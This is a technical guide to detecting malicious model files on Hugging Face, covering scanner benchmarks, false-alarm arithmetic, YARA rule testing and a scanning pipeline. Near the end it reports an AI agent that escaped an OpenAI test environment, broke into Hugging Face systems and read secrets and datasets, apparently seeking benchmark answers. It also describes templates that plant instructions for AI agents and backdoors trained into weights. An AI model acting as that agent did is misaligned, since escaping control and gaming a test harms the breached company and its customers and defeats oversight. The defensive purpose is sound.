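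Fickling's score is probably too high. Its percentages fit a test on 77 files, 28 of them malicious, so it apparently gave no usable result for the other 650 files in the collection. With the same error rates on the whole collection, its precision would be about 33% instead of 70%, because the whole collection has eight harmless files for every malicious one, while the 77 files have fewer than two. Precision and F1 depend on this ratio, so scores from a test collection don't apply to a hub where malicious files are much rarer.

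### The same scanners on other files

Two other collections allow a comparison. For *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 252 harmless and 84 malicious files to test PickleBall, a loader that works out from a library's source code which functions its models need and blocks the rest. Ali and Case later ran several scanners on the same files for *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). Qin and colleagues combined most of this collection with their own files to make PickleBench, which has 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

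Each cell in the next table gives recall first, then precision. The PickleBench precision figures again follow from the published rates.

| Scanner | *SafePickle* collection | PickleBall collection, run by Ali and Case | PickleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 97% / 11% | 94% / 83% | 100% / 24% |
| ModelScan | 100% / 10% | 89% / 82% | 92% / 67% |
| Fickling | 57% / 70% | 2% / 1% | 99% / 8% |

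Some of these differences come from how the researchers ran the tools. In *SafePickle*, ModelScan flagged every harmless file, even in the PickleBall collection. Kellas and colleagues counted only 16 false positives among that collection's 252 harmless files, as did Ali and Case. Since these two separate tests agree, *SafePickle* probably misread ModelScan's output or ran the tool incorrectly. Fickling's recall was 2% because it failed to parse PyTorch archives in that test.

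Results also depend on which files are tested. Picklescan flagged all 648 harmless files in the *SafePickle* collection but only about 7% of those in the PickleBall collection, in tests by the same researchers. One common cause of false positives is `getattr`, a built-in Python function that reads an attribute of an object. An attacker can use it to reach dangerous functions, but Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in models, none of them malicious.

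Models from the same library also tend to cause the same false positive. The PickleBall loader blocked all 84 malicious files but refused to load 51 harmless ones, 44 of which came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting also blocked every malicious file, but it refused 95 harmless ones, including all 63 YOLO models. Both would have had much lower false-positive rates on a collection with fewer YOLO models. A false-positive rate therefore means little without a list of the harmless files tested.

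Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file in both the PickleBall collection and PickleBench. Qin and colleagues attribute this to Fickling's default list of permitted imports, which leaves out the machine learning libraries that most models need. Trail of Bits measured a false alarm rate of about 1% with the longer list it made for models.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, had the best result on PickleBench. It found all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones per run, for an F1 of 0.966. A language model makes the final decision from a trace of the pickle's suspicious steps. DITTO missed 24 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Anyone who uses such a scanner should repeat the test whenever the language model changes.

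Error rates also need to count files that a scanner can't read. ModelScan gave no result for 218 of the 1,051 files in PickleBench, and the published rates leave those files out. About nine of them were malicious. Counting those as misses lowers ModelScan's recall from 92% to 83%.

### How few real attacks the collections contain

PickleBall and PickleBench use mostly the same malicious files. Kellas and colleagues took 82 of PickleBall's 84 from two earlier scanning studies, one of them MalHug, and built the other two themselves. PickleBench reuses 83 of those 84 and adds nine that researchers made to expose weaknesses in scanners. Three sets of published results therefore rest largely on one small group of files.

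That group is also biased in favour of scanners, because scanners found most of it. Scanners did worse on newer uploads. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which loads a model in isolation and monitors its system calls. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, it found 41 malicious ones. ModelScan detected 29% of these, compared with 89% in the PickleBall collection, and Picklescan's recall fell from 94% to 56%. This comparison is biased in ModelShield's favour, since the 41 are the ones it found, but it suggests that recall on old samples does not reliably predict recall on new ones.

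Many of the files labelled malicious would do no harm. When Ali and Case ran the 84 files with that label, one contained no payload, four failed before doing anything, and 23 ran without malicious behaviour. Most of the 23 only printed a message. Qin and colleagues separately found the file with no payload and removed it from their benchmark.

Harmless demonstration files make YARA rules harder to evaluate. `Pickle_Imports_Exec_Or_Eval` should match a pickle that calls `exec` to print a greeting, but a rule that looks for shell commands or network connections should not. If a test labels the file malicious, it counts a miss for the second rule even though that rule is working as intended. Labelling demonstrations, broken attacks and working attacks separately makes the results easier to interpret.

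Working attacks are scarce. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 malicious models as real-world malware. They kept scanning until August 19, 2026, covering another 224,164 models. They found 105 more malicious ones and describe two of those as real malware.

### Why ClamAV and VirusTotal say little about YARA

ClamAV is the closest to YARA of the tools in these tests, since it also compares files with a library of byte patterns. In *SafePickle* it found only three of 79 malicious files. But its signatures mainly describe ordinary malware, so this result reflects the attacks they cover, not what byte patterns can detect in a pickle. ClamAV's recall on the PickleBall collection was 27%.

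Rules written for pickles should do much better. Zhao and colleagues counted 27 occurrences of `exec`, 23 of `eval` and 18 of `os.system` or its Linux equivalent in pickle-based models, and MalHug's malicious models included 76 pickles. The researchers don't say how many of these occurrences were in the malicious files. If most were, a few short rules for those three functions would have matched most of the attacks known in 2024. The rules would have missed attacks that use less obvious functions, as opcode scanners with fixed lists also do.

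VirusTotal's figures are even less relevant. *SafePickle* looked up each file's MD5 hash on VirusTotal, without uploading the file, to see whether any antivirus engine had already flagged it. This method can recognise only exact copies of files that somebody had already submitted. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 52 malicious files, so VirusTotal apparently had no record of the rest.

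The researchers separately tested five operational attacks, four of which were files from the nullifAI case. Neither tool detected any of them, whereas Picklescan and ModelScan each detected four of the five.

The ClamAV result is more useful as evidence about false positives. ClamAV wrongly flagged one of 648 harmless files in the *SafePickle* collection and under 1% of those in the PickleBall collection. A pattern engine can therefore produce few false alarms on model files if its patterns are specific enough. The public rules that Siddiq and colleagues ran raised false alarms much more often, although they also work by matching patterns.

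### One real alert in 650

When attacks are rare, most of a scanner's alarms are false even if its false-positive rate is very low. For example, Ali and Case ran several static scanners on 10,000 models, and together the scanners flagged 565. Ali and Case checked all 565 and found eight malicious models, so 98.6% of the flags were wrong. ModelShield found five of the eight.

The problem gets worse at the scale of a whole hub. Malspark's scan of 3,273,389 repositories found five harmful ones. Suppose a rule set matches all five and wrongly matches 0.1% of the rest:

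```
harmless repositories    3,273,389 − 5             = 3,273,384
false alarms             3,273,384 × 0.001         ≈ 3,273
all alerts               3,273 + 5                 = 3,278
share that are real      5 / 3,278                 ≈ 1 in 650
```

This rule set has perfect recall and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless repositories, yet its precision is 0.15%. The next table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming each alert takes ten minutes to review.

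| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,734 | 1 in 6,500 | 5,500 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,273 | 1 in 650 | 550 hours |
| 0.01% | 327 | 1 in 66 | 55 hours |
| 0.001% | 33 | 1 in 8 | 6 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, one person can review every alert in a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.00015%. Automatically generated rules have much higher rates. The rules that *AutoPYara* (2026) generates for ordinary malware wrongly match about 1% of harmless files on average and about 0.2% in the best case.

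This example's count of harmful repositories is probably too low, because Malspark looked only at GGUF files. ModelShield's spring scan found 41 malicious models in 105,000. At that rate, the whole hub would contain about 1,280, and 28% of the alerts from a rule set with a 0.1% false-positive rate would be correct. If only the two cases of real malware count, the hub would contain about 62, and one alert in 54 would be correct. Counting demonstrations as attacks therefore raises the apparent precision by a factor of about fifteen.

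At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company that downloads 500 models a year would see only about one false alarm every two years, which is no burden. It could even tolerate a rate of 1%, or five false alarms a year, if that improved recall. Rule authors should therefore publish the false-positive rate and the number of files they tested, so that each user can work out how many false alarms to expect.

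False alarms on a hub also come in groups, because publishers copy from each other. Hundreds of GGUF files often share one chat template, so a rule that wrongly matches a common template can raise thousands of alerts. A reviewer can dismiss them together if the pipeline groups alerts by the hash of the matched template or script.

### A harmless collection large enough to test a rule

A rule with no false positives in a small test can still have a high false-positive rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of no false positives in *n* independent harmless files is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so a clean result on *n* files shows only that the rate is probably below 3/*n*. ModelShield's zero false positives on 252 harmless files are compatible with a true rate of 1.2%. To support a claim that its rate is below 0.001%, a rule has to produce no false positives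 on about 300,000 harmless files.

That number is realistic for small files. If configuration files average a few kilobytes, 300,000 of them take up roughly a gigabyte. For Python code, the 67,009 files that Siddiq and colleagues found could run during loading would support a claim of about 0.005%. Downloading 300,000 large weight files to test a rule is impractical, but the arithmetic from the GGUF section covers most of the risk of chance matches, and a few hundred gigabytes of real weights in several number formats can show where real data differs from random data.

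Size doesn't help if the collection lacks the files most likely to confuse a rule. Each format should include some known difficult cases:

| Format | Harmless files to include | Rules they test |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and PyTorch | YOLO models, text classifiers with large vocabularies, files in PyTorch's older formats, TorchScript archives | Dangerous imports, embedded Python |
| GGUF | Every distinct chat template, coding models with PowerShell tools, several number formats | Commands in templates, embedded programs |
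| Safetensors | Large files, and files whose first byte is `80` | Mismatched file types |
| JSON | Configurations with `auto_map`, tokenizers with lists in that field | Custom code |
| Python | Loaders that compile GPU code, training scripts that upload models | Fetching and running code, theft through the hub |
| Notebooks | Tutorials that install Ollama, notebooks with saved images | Shell commands, short patterns |

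Popular models are a reasonable source of harmless files, but popularity doesn't prove that a file is harmless. Kellas and colleagues also looked at scanner results for their popular models and traced unexpected functions to the libraries' source code. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 recent pickle-based files they found labelled "unsafe" by Hugging Face, and none turned out to be malicious. Such files belong in a harmless collection because a scanner has already flagged them wrongly.

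### Known attacks and altered copies

Malicious samples should not be split at random, because copies of the same attack would end up in both the set used to write a rule and the set used to test it. Zhao and colleagues describe ten malicious models from a single account, `star23`, with reverse shells that connected to servers in several countries. A rule based on five of them would very likely match the other five, but that result would not measure its recall on other people's attacks.

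The rule writer should set aside whole campaigns for testing and not look at them until the rule is finished. A rule for a single malware family is an exception, because it is meant to find more of the same campaign. Its samples should be split by date instead. In the fake Privacy Filter case, for example, the rule writer could use the April loaders to write the rule and the May loader to test it.

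*SafePickle* shows how much a random split can overstate a detector's performance. Its random forest wrongly flagged 3% of harmless files held back from the paper's own collection, but 39% of those in the PickleBall collection. On the PickleBall files, Picklescan had a false positive rate of about 7% and higher recall than the random forest.

Testing a rule on altered copies of a sample shows how long the rule is likely to last. The rule's author can replace the sample's payload with something harmless, such as writing a text file, then make changes that ordinary software or a lazy attacker would make. Changes to a pickle include saving it with another protocol, removing unused instructions and compressing the archive. Changes to a script include new names, a new address and different formatting. Ali and Case ran a test of this kind with ten loading-path variants. ModelScan detected two,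 Picklescan and Fickling three each, and ModelAudit, another static scanner, five. None of the four scanners detected a pickle inside any of the five compressed versions of joblib, a format common in scientific Python.

A rule doesn't have to match every altered copy. An indicator rule that looks for a known address will miss a copy with a new one, which is acceptable if the rule's author expected it. The test collection should record the expected result for each copy, so that a later edit can't weaken the rule unnoticed. It should also record whether YARA scanned the packed file or its extracted contents. Otherwise, a miss caused by a missing unpacker could be blamed on the pattern.

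### Run time and severity

Published run times are mostly per file, which is of little use for weight files because their sizes range from a few bytes to tens of gigabytes. A rule's author should time the whole rule set with and without the new rule, on the same weights, and divide the difference by the number of gigabytes. Small text files need a separate measurement because opening each file takes up most of the scan time.

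The slowest file matters as much as the average. In the tests by Ali and Case, Picklescan took a median of 0.07 seconds per model but over two minutes for the slowest. VirusTotal's 90-second limit would have cut off that scan. The test should count a timeout as an incomplete scan and fail any new rule that causes one.

Each rule also needs a severity level that tells the pipeline what to do with a match. The level should depend on the measured false-positive rate as well as on how serious the attack would be. A rule for stolen credentials that matches one training script in fifty can't block downloads, however serious the theft. Three levels are enough for most teams, and the first two lead to the same actions as in `check_repository`:

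- **Hold:** the rule had no false positives on the full harmless collection for its format.
- **Inspect:** the rule had some false positives, but few enough to check.
- **Record:** the match describes the file, as `GGUF_With_Chat_Template` does, and raises no alert unless another rule combines it with something else.

The JT rule that produced most of Siddiq and colleagues' matches belongs in the last group, if a model scanner needs it at all. Removing that rule would have cut their matches on Hugging Face by more than four fifths.

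### When to retire a rule

Old rules can stop working without anyone noticing. Siddiq and colleagues started with 70 public sources of YARA rules but could compile rules from only 25, because the others were out of date for the YARA version they used. A compilation error is at least visible. A rule that compiles but no longer matches its own sample is harder to spot, so each rule should name a file that it must match:

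```
meta:
    date     = "2026-12-05"
    severity = "hold"
    sample   = "privacy-filter-2026-05/loader.py"
    review   = "2027-06-05"
```

A test program can read these entries. After every edit and every new release of the engine, it should check that the rule still matches its sample and scan the harmless collection again.

On the review date, somebody decides whether to keep the rule. Indicator rules go out of date fastest. Once an address is dead, its rule can move from the daily scan to a separate set for searching old downloads, where infected files may remain for years. Behaviour rules usually last longer, but they produce more false alarms when a popular library adopts a technique that used to be suspicious. The rule's author can then narrow it or lower its severity.

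A lack of matches is a poor reason to delete a rule. Only a handful of repositories among millions are harmful, so a precise, working rule may match nothing for years.

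## YARA as one layer of a scanning pipeline

Each of the five cases leaves a gap that YARA can't close and another check can.

| Case | File attacked | What a YARA rule can match | What it misses | Check for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike, Mythic and Metasploit samples, 2022 | Pickle files | The `exec` import and names of Windows memory functions | Dangerous imports that the rule's author didn't list | Opcode scanner with a list of permitted imports |
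| nullifAI, 2025 | PyTorch pickles in 7z archives | A 7z signature under a PyTorch name | The compressed pickle | Unpacking before the scan |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | `loader.py` | The encoded address, and code that fetches, decodes and runs | The command and the infostealer, which were on other servers | Data-flow analysis and network limits |
| `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, November 2026 | `config.json` and the modules it names | `auto_map`, and code that sends secrets to the hub | The link between the two files | A program that follows imports |
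| Mir2k and timdedid, November 2026 | GGUF files | Commands in the template and a readable Windows program | The compressed program | A parser that finds the end of the tensor data |

Byte patterns were useful only because these attackers put code or text around a model's weights and did not have to change the weights themselves. Every attack also needed an outgoing connection to fetch a second program, open a shell or send out stolen data. Even ollie, which Mir2k shipped inside the model file, needs one to send passwords to its owner.

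A library runs the code in pickles and custom modules while it loads the model, but a person has to run `loader.py` or Mir2k's PowerShell line, and an agent has to follow timdedid's instruction. A test that only monitors the model as it loads would therefore miss the attacks that need a person or an agent.

### Checks before the download

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware at each commit. It shows a warning if the scanner marks a file as unsafe. A file without a label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Someone who downloads models with a script can easily overlook both the warning and the missing label.

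A second scan lists the functions that each pickle imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

Two partner companies also scan model files. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers pickle, Keras and other formats and, according to the *Third-party scanner* page about it, benefits from reports by bounty hunters. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model and tries to judge whether the code is malicious, because such code often isn't, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. The same page links to a demonstration repository, `mcpotato/42-eicar-street`, whose `danger.dat` file sets off the scanners. A team can use the repository to check that its own pipeline reads the hub's results correctly.

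Since October 2025 the site has also shown results from VirusTotal, with a link to the full report. At the time, VirusTotal was adding support for the pickle tools Picklescan, ModelScan and safepickle.

Cisco, which develops the open-source antivirus engine ClamAV, took over the scanning of all public files on Hugging Face in 2025. Cisco says that ClamAV can now detect dangerous code in `.pt` and `.pkl` files, and that version 1.5 also identifies model files by type. The new signatures work in older versions too. *Pickle Scanning* still states that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, but it also describes safetensors as an experiment, so the passage is probably years old. The effectiveness of the new detection is uncertain, because ClamAV had low recall in the published tests.

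Another Cisco system, Cerberus, receives a notice whenever someone updates a repository. It then inspects the repository, partly by running files in a sandbox. Cisco feeds the results to its web gateway, email filter and endpoint software, which can block a download or stop a user from opening the file.

A model that passes the hub's scan should still go through every later check. The hub's scanner didn't flag the nullifAI files as unsafe, and `mistral-7b-utterance` drew no warning. A bad result doesn't prove that a model is malicious, either. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* notes that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones aren't marked.

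The link with VirusTotal also affects privacy. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories where an attacker had left tools and stolen credentials. Hugging Face had uploaded all the files in both to VirusTotal for scanning, and subscribers could still read them there after the incident. Researchers benefit because they can search these files with YARA rules, but a company that uploads its own unreleased model may expose it to other subscribers, while looking up the file's hash reveals much less.

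### YARA rules inside ClamAV

ClamAV accepts YARA rules. It loads them from `.yar` or `.yara` files in its signature folder and applies them to every file it scans and everything it unpacks. ClamAV (2015) presented the unpacking as a key benefit. NVISO's *Hunting with YARA rules and ClamAV* (2017) demonstrated it on a ZIP archive, where the standard YARA tool failed to find the file inside.

This would spare a team some of the work of writing an unpacker, but ClamAV supports only part of the language. Several rules from the earlier sections need changes:

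| Restriction in ClamAV | Rule affected | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| No external variables | `Python_Fetch_Decode_Run`, `Config_Names_Custom_Code` and others that test `filename` | Remove the test and accept more false positives |
| Each piece of a pattern between wildcards needs at least two bytes | `Pickle_Imports_Exec_Or_Eval`, where a gap precedes a single `93` | Write out the usual endings, `94 93` and `93`, directly after each function name |
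| Every rule needs a pattern of its own | `Sends_Secrets_To_Hub`, which only combines two other rules | Copy the patterns of both into one rule |
| ClamAV standardises plain text before matching | `Fake_Privacy_Filter_Loader` and other script rules | Run the scan with `--normalize=no` |

ClamAV also rejects modules, global rules and compiled rule files, and allows at most 64 patterns per rule. It evaluates a condition only when patterns match, so a rule that tests only the file size needs a dummy clause such as `($abc or not $abc)`. NVISO's 2017 list of unsupported features includes tags and private rules, but the current documentation no longer lists them. The 2015 announcement lists `nocase`, `fullword`, `wide` and `ascii` as text modifiers. YARA added `base64` in 2020, so a rule author should test that modifier in ClamAV or write out the three encoded forms by hand.

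For these reasons, it makes sense to use ClamAV as an extra scanner with its own copy of the simpler rules, and to run the full set in YARA-X on files that a separate program has unpacked. If the 2-gigabyte limit that KIberblick reports for Hugging Face's virus scan also applies to a local ClamAV installation, large weight files need YARA-X anyway.

### From a threat report to a rule pack

New rules need a quick way into the pipeline that doesn't let a bad one stop everybody's work. Cisco has published an account of its own process, for a product that filters the prompts and answers of language models. As Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model*, explain, a program collects research papers and security reports every night and gives each one a priority:

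```
priority = (technique + 0.5 × models + credibility + 0.5 × ease) / 3
```

"Technique" and "models" score how much the attack method and the affected models matter to Cisco. "Credibility" rates the source, and "ease" rates how easily an attacker could use the method and how readily Cisco could build a defence. With scores of 5, 3, 4 and 4, the priority is 12.5 / 3, or about 4.2 out of 5. Analysts read the reports that score above a threshold.

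If an attack has a recognisable wording, an analyst writes a YARA rule for it. The team then tests the rule on stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate ones, and checks the rule's metadata. Swanda and colleagues value YARA here mainly because writing a rule takes far less time than retraining one of their machine learning detectors, although the detectors recognise more variants.

*AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026) calls the finished product "signature packs." The release system keeps several versions of its detectors so that Cisco can return to an old one. It can also run a new version in shadow mode, recording the results without acting on them.

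These packs inspect prompts. Cisco's separate scanner for model files combines format parsers with ClamAV, according to Chang. But the same process would suit model files just as well, with the harmless collection from the previous section replacing the stored prompts. Numbering the packs is especially useful because, if every scan result records the pack's number, a team can list all the models it approved before a particular rule existed.

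### One repository from download to approval

Suppose a team wants to use `example-org/chat-7b`, a fictional language model. The repository contains the usual kinds of files: safetensors weights, an older copy of the same weights in `pytorch_model.bin`, a `config.json` with an `auto_map`, two Python modules and a chat template.

In the table, "hold" blocks the model and "inspect" escalates it to a slower check, as in `check_repository`.

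| Step | Hold | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pin a revision | The hub has disabled the repository | The account is new or imitates a known publisher |
| 2. Quarantine | A file's hash belongs to known malware | The hub shows a warning or no result |
| 3. Identify and unpack | The unpacker can't read a file to the end | A file's content doesn't fit its name |
| 4. YARA | A hold rule matches, or the scan times out | An inspect rule matches |
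| 5. Opcode and format parsers | A pickle imports a function that can run code, or data follows the last tensor | An import or chat template is new to the team |
| 6. Code analysis | Downloaded text reaches a new process, or secrets reach an upload | The code uses the network or starts programs without such a link |
| 7. Trial load | The model tries to connect somewhere, starts an unexpected program or opens decoy credentials | The load crashes or times out |
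| 8. Human review | The reviewer finds harm or can't explain the code | The reviewer needs a specialist |
| 9. Signing | A file differs from the scanned copy | None |
| 10. Admission to the registry | The signature is missing or invalid | None |

The pipeline first records the full commit hash, since the publisher can change a branch after the scan. The `snapshot_download` function in Hugging Face's Python library takes this hash as its `revision` and downloads the files without loading them. A signature on the commit confirms who made it, but *Pickle Scanning* points out that a signature doesn't make the file safe.

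The files go to a storage area that model servers can't read. A worker computes their SHA-256 hashes, looks them up and requests the hub's own scan results. It then identifies each file's type from its content. In this example, `pytorch_model.bin` is an ordinary PyTorch archive, and the worker extracts `data.pkl` from it.

YARA comes next because it can search every file, including types the team has no parser for. On `chat-7b` it produces one match, `Config_Names_Custom_Code`, so the pipeline traces the two modules. The parsers then find only the usual PyTorch imports in the pickle, and the safetensors header accounts for the whole file. The template's hash is on the team's list of reviewed templates.

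Code analysis finds that one module starts a compiler to build GPU code. The command contains nothing from the network, so the result is "inspect", and a reviewer looks at the module later. If one of these static checks had resulted in a hold, the others should still have run to help the reviewer, but the trial load should have been skipped because it would start suspected malware without an analyst watching.

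### The trial load

For the trial, the pipeline starts a fresh virtual machine with no network connection and no real credentials. A script loads the model, asks it a few questions and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to reach. Ali and Case used the same principle in ModelShield. Harmless libraries also try to contact the hub, but setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops Hugging Face's own libraries from doing so, so any remaining attempt stands out.

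The monitor can still detect a stager's attempt to reach its server when the network is blocked, and that attempt is enough for a hold. Loading a model shouldn't require reading a Kubernetes token, so the pipeline can also plant a fake one as a decoy and watch whether anything opens it.

The choice of test questions matters for GGUF models. Even "Hello" should expose the armed Mir2k template, and almost any set of test questions contains timdedid's trigger, "What is". Scanning the full prompt that the template produces is better than scanning the answer, because a small model may ignore the instruction, but its text will still be in the prompt. The `$c_` patterns from `GGUF_Template_Contains_Command` work on that text without changes.

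A trial load wouldn't have started `loader.py`, since no library imports it. To test such a script, the pipeline has to follow the README as a user would. It also has to watch the network log, because the script hides its errors.

Malware can also recognise a test machine. Claw Times reports that the infostealer in that attack checked for virtual machines, sandboxes and debuggers. A test run that shows no malicious behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and it should never override a hold from an earlier step.

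### Approval and rescanning

The reviewer of `chat-7b` gets the chain from `config.json` to the compiler call and reads the module. If the code does what a GPU extension needs, the model passes. The team leaves `pytorch_model.bin` out of the approved copy because the safetensors files hold the same weights. The team was still right to scan that pickle file first, because a malicious pickle would have been a reason to reject everything else from that publisher.

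A signing program then writes a record like this one and signs it:

```
source:       example-org/chat-7b
commit:       (full commit hash)
files:        (name and SHA-256 of each approved file)
removed:      pytorch_model.bin
custom code:  two modules, approved after review
rule pack:    2026-12-05
scanners:     (name and version of each)
```

The signature lets a server check that nobody has changed the files since the review, but it can't make up for a mistake in the review. The files and the record go to an internal registry, and the model servers load models only from there.

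The whole procedure repeats for each new revision, but the pipeline can reuse results for files whose hashes haven't changed, as long as the rules and scanners are the same. Even a small change needs a scan. The Mir2k trigger, for example, arrived in a template update, and pinning the earlier revision would have kept it out.

New rules are the other reason to rescan. A registry of 500 models at 11 gigabytes each, the average for GGUF repositories in Malspark's scan, holds 5.5 terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, YARA-X reads that in about an hour and a half, so a team can run every new rule pack over the whole registry each night. The team should also rescan when a parser is updated, especially if the update fixes a missed detection. If an approved model then matches a hold rule, the registry should stop serving it at once. Incident responders can use the registry's access log to find which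 machines have already loaded it.

A newly disclosed flaw in a loading library can also change what counts as dangerous. Before NVD published *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* on May 24, 2026, few reviewers would have objected to the `_attn_implementation_internal` field in `config.json`. After that, a team with a registry could search all its configurations for the field in seconds.

### Protections that don't depend on detection

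Some protections work without recognising an attack, and the simplest is Safetensors. For models that exist only as pickles, PyTorch has used `weights_only=True` by default since version 2.6. With this setting, the loader stops with an error at any import outside a short list, even if the imported function isn't known to be dangerous.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off prevents `auto_map` from importing Python. Limits on the machine reduce the harm if the other protections fail. A server without outgoing connections can't download a second program, and a server without long-lived credentials has little worth stealing.

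Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* recommends using safetensors, avoiding pickles and refusing remote code, and it comes close to arguing that these measures should replace scanners. The security company found several ways past two popular pickle scanners and concluded that users can't trust such tools to detect malicious models.

This argument is largely right for load-time attacks. `weights_only` would have stopped the 2022 pickles in `torch.load`, and the nullifAI pickles after someone unpacked them. Refusing remote code would have stopped the Python modules in `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. No YARA rule offers protection that broad, so a team with time for only one measure should set these defaults rather than write rules.

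Safetensors would not have been enough in the other two cases. The fake Privacy Filter could have shipped perfect safetensors weights and still worked, because the user ran a script next to them. Safetensors would have kept out ollie but not timdedid's instruction to agents because, as Düzgün notes, models in that format carry the same kind of chat template. Checkmarx's own list includes a thorough review of any code that comes with a model, but a company that downloads hundreds of models needs some kind of scanner to choose what people read.

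Defaults can also fail, as `trust_remote_code` did with CVE-2026-4372, leaving teams that relied on the flag alone unprotected. The attack required the `kernels` package, which *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes as common on GPU servers. People had downloaded the vulnerable versions of `transformers` about 232 million times before the fix, but that count includes automated and repeated downloads, so far fewer machines were at risk.

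More often, people switch a protection off because it gets in their way. `weights_only` also blocks many harmless models, and a researcher who needs one of them will probably set the option to false, which removes the protection entirely. A better option is for the pipeline to load the pickle on an isolated machine after the static checks, save the weights as safetensors and admit only the new file. If the model needs special classes, somebody has to rebuild them from reviewed code.

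If servers load everything from an internal registry, a firewall can block their access to the hub completely. Only the quarantine worker that downloads new models still needs access. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes how one attacker sent stolen data out through the hub, a route that stays open as long as servers download models from there.

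YARA adds little to the safety of servers that have no outbound network access and use only safetensors weights, built-in architectures and reviewed templates. It is still useful on laptops, where people run scripts and notebooks, and for searching old downloads after a new attack becomes public.

### Why scanners need isolation

A scanning pipeline deliberately collects hostile files and opens them with complicated software, which can be dangerous. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems through the workers that process datasets. The agent had escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was testing its hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the benchmark's solutions.

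Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that a malicious dataset had run code on a worker. The company's longer account of July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrects part of this. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent used two weaknesses in the same data loader. The first only let it read files. A file in HDF5, a format for large arrays, can name another file on the disk as the source of its data, and the agent used this to make the worker return its own source code and environment variables, including secrets and tokens. The second let the agent run code through a Jinja template in the dataset's configuration.

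From there the agent reached the cluster, the cloud provider's metadata service and the source-code systems. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days. It read five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark, and the company found no changes to public models.

A model scanner does both things that the data-processing workers in this attack did. Older Keras models (`.h5`) are HDF5 files, so a scanner that reads them with an ordinary HDF5 library has to deal with the same feature, and a trial load renders Jinja chat templates. The YARA rule `Reads_Machine_Secrets` might have caught the first step, since it matches paths such as `/proc/self/environ` in any file where they are readable. It is not a reliable defense, because the next attacker can request a different file.

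Forkast concludes from the incident that network controls don't help against a flaw in local processing. That holds for the first file read, but the agent's later steps required connections that a scanning worker doesn't need. The agent received its results through Hugging Face's own interface and through datasets it had set up as drop points, and it then moved from the worker to other systems.

Each repository should therefore get its own virtual machine, which the pipeline deletes after the scan. The machine receives a read-only copy of the files and returns a short report in a fixed format. It has no credentials, no approval-signing key, and no access to the network or the metadata service. The program that reads the report has to treat it as untrusted too, because a scanner compromised by a malicious file can falsely report "no finding". A second worker running different software makes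 a false report harder to pass off.

Hugging Face's repairs follow the same logic. It closed both paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Forkast adds that the company blocked workers from the metadata service and limited an internal connection service to separate credentials for each cluster. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the older lesson that anything that executes code should be isolated, and that machine accounts should have few rights and short-lived credentials.

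### Backdoors learned in training

No file scan can find a backdoor that a model has learned. An attacker can train a model to respond to a certain phrase with a certain behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving a false answer. This produces a valid weight file with slightly different numbers. The file contains no readable instruction, address or trigger phrase, and another training run on the same examples would produce different bytes. A YARA rule therefore has nothing to match, an opcode scanner finds no imports, and safetensors stores the altered numbers like any others. Chang's framework for Cisco lists backdoors as a threat in every model format, including safetensors and GGUF.

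A hash can show that the weights differ from the developer's original, but the weights of every legitimate fine-tuned version differ too. Testing the model's behaviour reveals a backdoor only if a test happens to contain the trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts per second would take about 32 years. The attacker could also choose a longer phrase, or a condition that isn't a phrase.

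The remaining defences are to know who trained the model and on what data, and to limit what the model can do. A hidden instruction, whether it comes from the weights or from a poisoned template, can do less harm if the agent needs approval to send money or run commands.
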